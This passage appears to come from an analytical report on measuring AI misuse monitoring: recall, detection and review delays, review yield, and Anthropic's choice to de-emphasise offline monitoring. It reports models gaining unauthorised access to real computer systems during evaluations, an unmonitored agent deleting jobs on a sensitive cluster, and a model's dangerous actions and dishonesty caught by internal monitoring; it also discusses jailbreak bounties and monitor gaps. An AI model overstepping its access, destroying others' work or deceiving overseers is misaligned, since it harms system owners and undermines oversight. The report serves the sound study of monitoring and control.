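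Anthropic's rescan of its feedback platforms was not designed to measure recall. The random sample that staff read came from red-teaming transcripts, according to The Next Web, so it could not show what the newer model had missed in ordinary traffic. Reading a few thousand unflagged transcripts would have given a loose bound on how much the model had missed.

### Incidents that come to light another way

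When an operator learns of an incident from someone else, its monitoring has missed something or caught it too late. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic found it only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

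Anthropic concedes that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but, for the rest, generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. According to ai.rud.is, an unmonitored agent deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster and was discovered through the damage it did.

Such incidents don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. They also overrepresent misuse with a visible victim, since the owner of a deleted job complains, while someone who obtains dangerous instructions has no reason to tell anyone. The operator can still learn a lot by tracing each incident through the pipeline to see whether the monitor read the traffic, what score it gave, whether a filter dropped the flag and whether a reviewer dismissed it. Missing coverage and a poor score need different repairs, and neither repair will help if the flag was dismissed by a hurried reviewer.

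A lack of outside reports is weak evidence that the log missed nothing. Anthropic pays companies to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and for stolen keys to its models. In February 2026 it reported that these searches had found no universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole range of dangerous questions, but that it was hard to tell whether none existed or the searchers had failed to get into the right places.

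### Time to detection and review delay

A flag has little value if the harm is over before anyone acts. For each confirmed case, an operator should record when the harmful activity began, when the monitor flagged it and when a reviewer reached a decision. Time to detection runs from the start of the activity to the flag, and review delay runs from the flag to the decision.

Measuring the time to discover misuse separately from the time to contain it shows where to spend money. When contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models, the access stayed open for several weeks, but the company contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, so faster reviewers would have made almost no difference.

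How much delay an operator can accept depends on the misuse. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a group of data thieves who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another break-in, the group went from one developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

If harm accumulates evenly, a decision after one day prevents 95% of the harm from a three-week campaign, and a decision after a week prevents 67%. A next-day decision prevents none of the harm from a three-hour break-in. In the earlier cost example, logging was worthwhile only if review could prevent about 26% of the harm. To prevent that much in the three-hour break-in, the monitor and the reviewer together would have just over two hours.

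The average review delay can mislead because it leaves out cases that are still waiting for a decision. Suppose the monitor flags 100 cases on Monday, reviewers decide 80 within a day, and 20 are still waiting ten days later. The average delay for decided cases is under a day, and it would be even lower if reviewers ignored more of the difficult ones. The share of all flagged cases decided within 24 hours, here 80%, includes the waiting cases in its total. Time to detection has a similar bias because it leaves out undetected cases, and this bias is harder to remove. Planted cases help here too, since the operator knows when each one began.

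### Harm prevented per hour of review

An hour of review is worth the number of cases read, multiplied by the chance that each is harmful, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that review prevents. The table uses the earlier costs, with a harm of 1,000, half of it preventable, and five minutes per case. At 5 per review, an hour's 12 reviews cost 60.

| Cases reviewed | Chance that a case is harmful | Harm prevented per hour |
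|---|---|---|
| All flags from the first monitor | 0.9% | 54 |
| Flags that the second monitor keeps | 26% | 1,588 |
| Unflagged conversations just below the threshold | 0.04% | 2.4 |

Reading everything the first monitor flags costs slightly more than it saves. After the second monitor, each hour of reading saves about 26 times its cost. Extending the log to the band below the threshold would waste money, even though the whole queue's average might still look good. An operator deciding whether to hire another reviewer should therefore look at the cases that reviewer would read, not at the average.

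Yield can also mislead if it is the only target. The second monitor raises the yield thirtyfold, but it discards 18 harmful conversations, and the total harm prevented in a day falls from 45,000 to 36,000. An operator could raise the yield further by reviewing only the one or two most blatant cases a day, so reports of yield need to include an estimate of recall.

The share of harm that review prevents is the least certain number in the calculation. For mild misuse such as spam, an operator can measure it by randomizing the order in which cases of equal priority are reviewed, then comparing how many more spam messages came from the accounts that waited longer for review. Delaying review of a suspected violent threat to make this comparison would be wrong, so operators will still have to estimate the figure by judgement for severe misuse.

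### The dispute over offline monitoring

In May 2025 Anthropic gave two reasons for monitoring its customers' use offline to protect against chemical and biological weapons. Offline classifiers can do better than live ones because they have more time and computing power, and they might reveal which jailbreaks people were using or how often people discovered new ones. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize", but it published no figures with this judgement.

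One argument for the decision is that Anthropic had other ways to find weaknesses in its classifiers. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 of these hackers have been active in an average month. They try to get answers to eight set biology questions, and an automated check grades whether each answer is informative. When an attempt succeeds, engineers know the method and the harmful aim, so they can start on a fix. A flagged exchange from customer traffic might only be a biologist asking about a dangerous organism, and someone would have to work out whether anything had gone wrong.

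But a bounty can't show whether a customer is using a jailbreak. The searches for jailbreaks on sale give better evidence of that, but they miss anyone who keeps a method private. Anthropic's description of the threat also supports delayed review. The company expects a non-expert who wanted to build a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would leave time to notice the account and close it. It is unsure about this, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

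The decision seems at odds with the cost model. In the earlier example, a harm of 1,000,000 made review worthwhile even at a 1 in 100,000 chance that the case was harmful. Even the highest-scoring flags may have been less likely than that to be harmful, or reviewers may rarely have been able to tell what a user intended and so could prevent very little. Or the reviews may have been worthwhile, but the same staff could do more good by improving the live classifiers. The word "prioritize" fits this last explanation best, although Anthropic has not said which one applies.

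The eleven-month gap on the feedback platforms is evidence against the decision. A separate offline monitor would probably have flagged the red-teamers' requests within weeks, and someone might then have asked why the live classifiers had logged nothing. But Anthropic overlooked those platforms in its February assessment, so it might have left them out of offline monitoring too.

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had expanded offline monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. This doesn't reverse the February judgement, because Anthropic controls these agents. When it finds a problem, it can change their permissions or retrain the model without guessing what a stranger intends. Monitoring is also less intrusive here because employees are using company systems for work. In April, Anthropic said the internal pipeline had surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions by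 its Mythos Preview model, as well as several instances of dishonesty that nothing else had detected. Researchers found these by reading about 50 transcripts a week.

The August risk report gives mixed evidence on customer traffic. thezvi found that its discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports, which suggests that the February judgement still stands. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also uses the report to apply its argument for 30-day retention to biological weapons development as well as cyberattacks. That argument is close to the 2025 case for offline monitoring, but it emphasises connecting requests rather than finding jailbreaks.

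Anthropic's September threat report shows that investigation after the fact can lead to action in other areas. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. It also covers biological misuse. However, WDBO, an American news station, reports that Anthropic's systems blocked the request in one of those cases, which is evidence for live classifiers. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to estimate recall or yield.

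OpenAI's experience with threats of violence also supports reviewing customers' conversations. Its monitor flagged the Tumbler Ridge account months before the shooting. OpenAI made at least 200 referrals in one quarter, so its reviewers found many cases they considered worth acting on, although the number of referrals doesn't measure how much harm they prevented.

Better figures could narrow the disagreement. For each kind of misuse, a developer could publish how many hours its reviewers spent, how many harmful cases they confirmed that other safeguards had missed, and what the company did about them. If reviewers had found no such cases in 1,000 hours of checking biology flags, but 40 in 1,000 hours of checking stolen accounts, Anthropic's February decision and its decision to keep the data would both be easy to defend.
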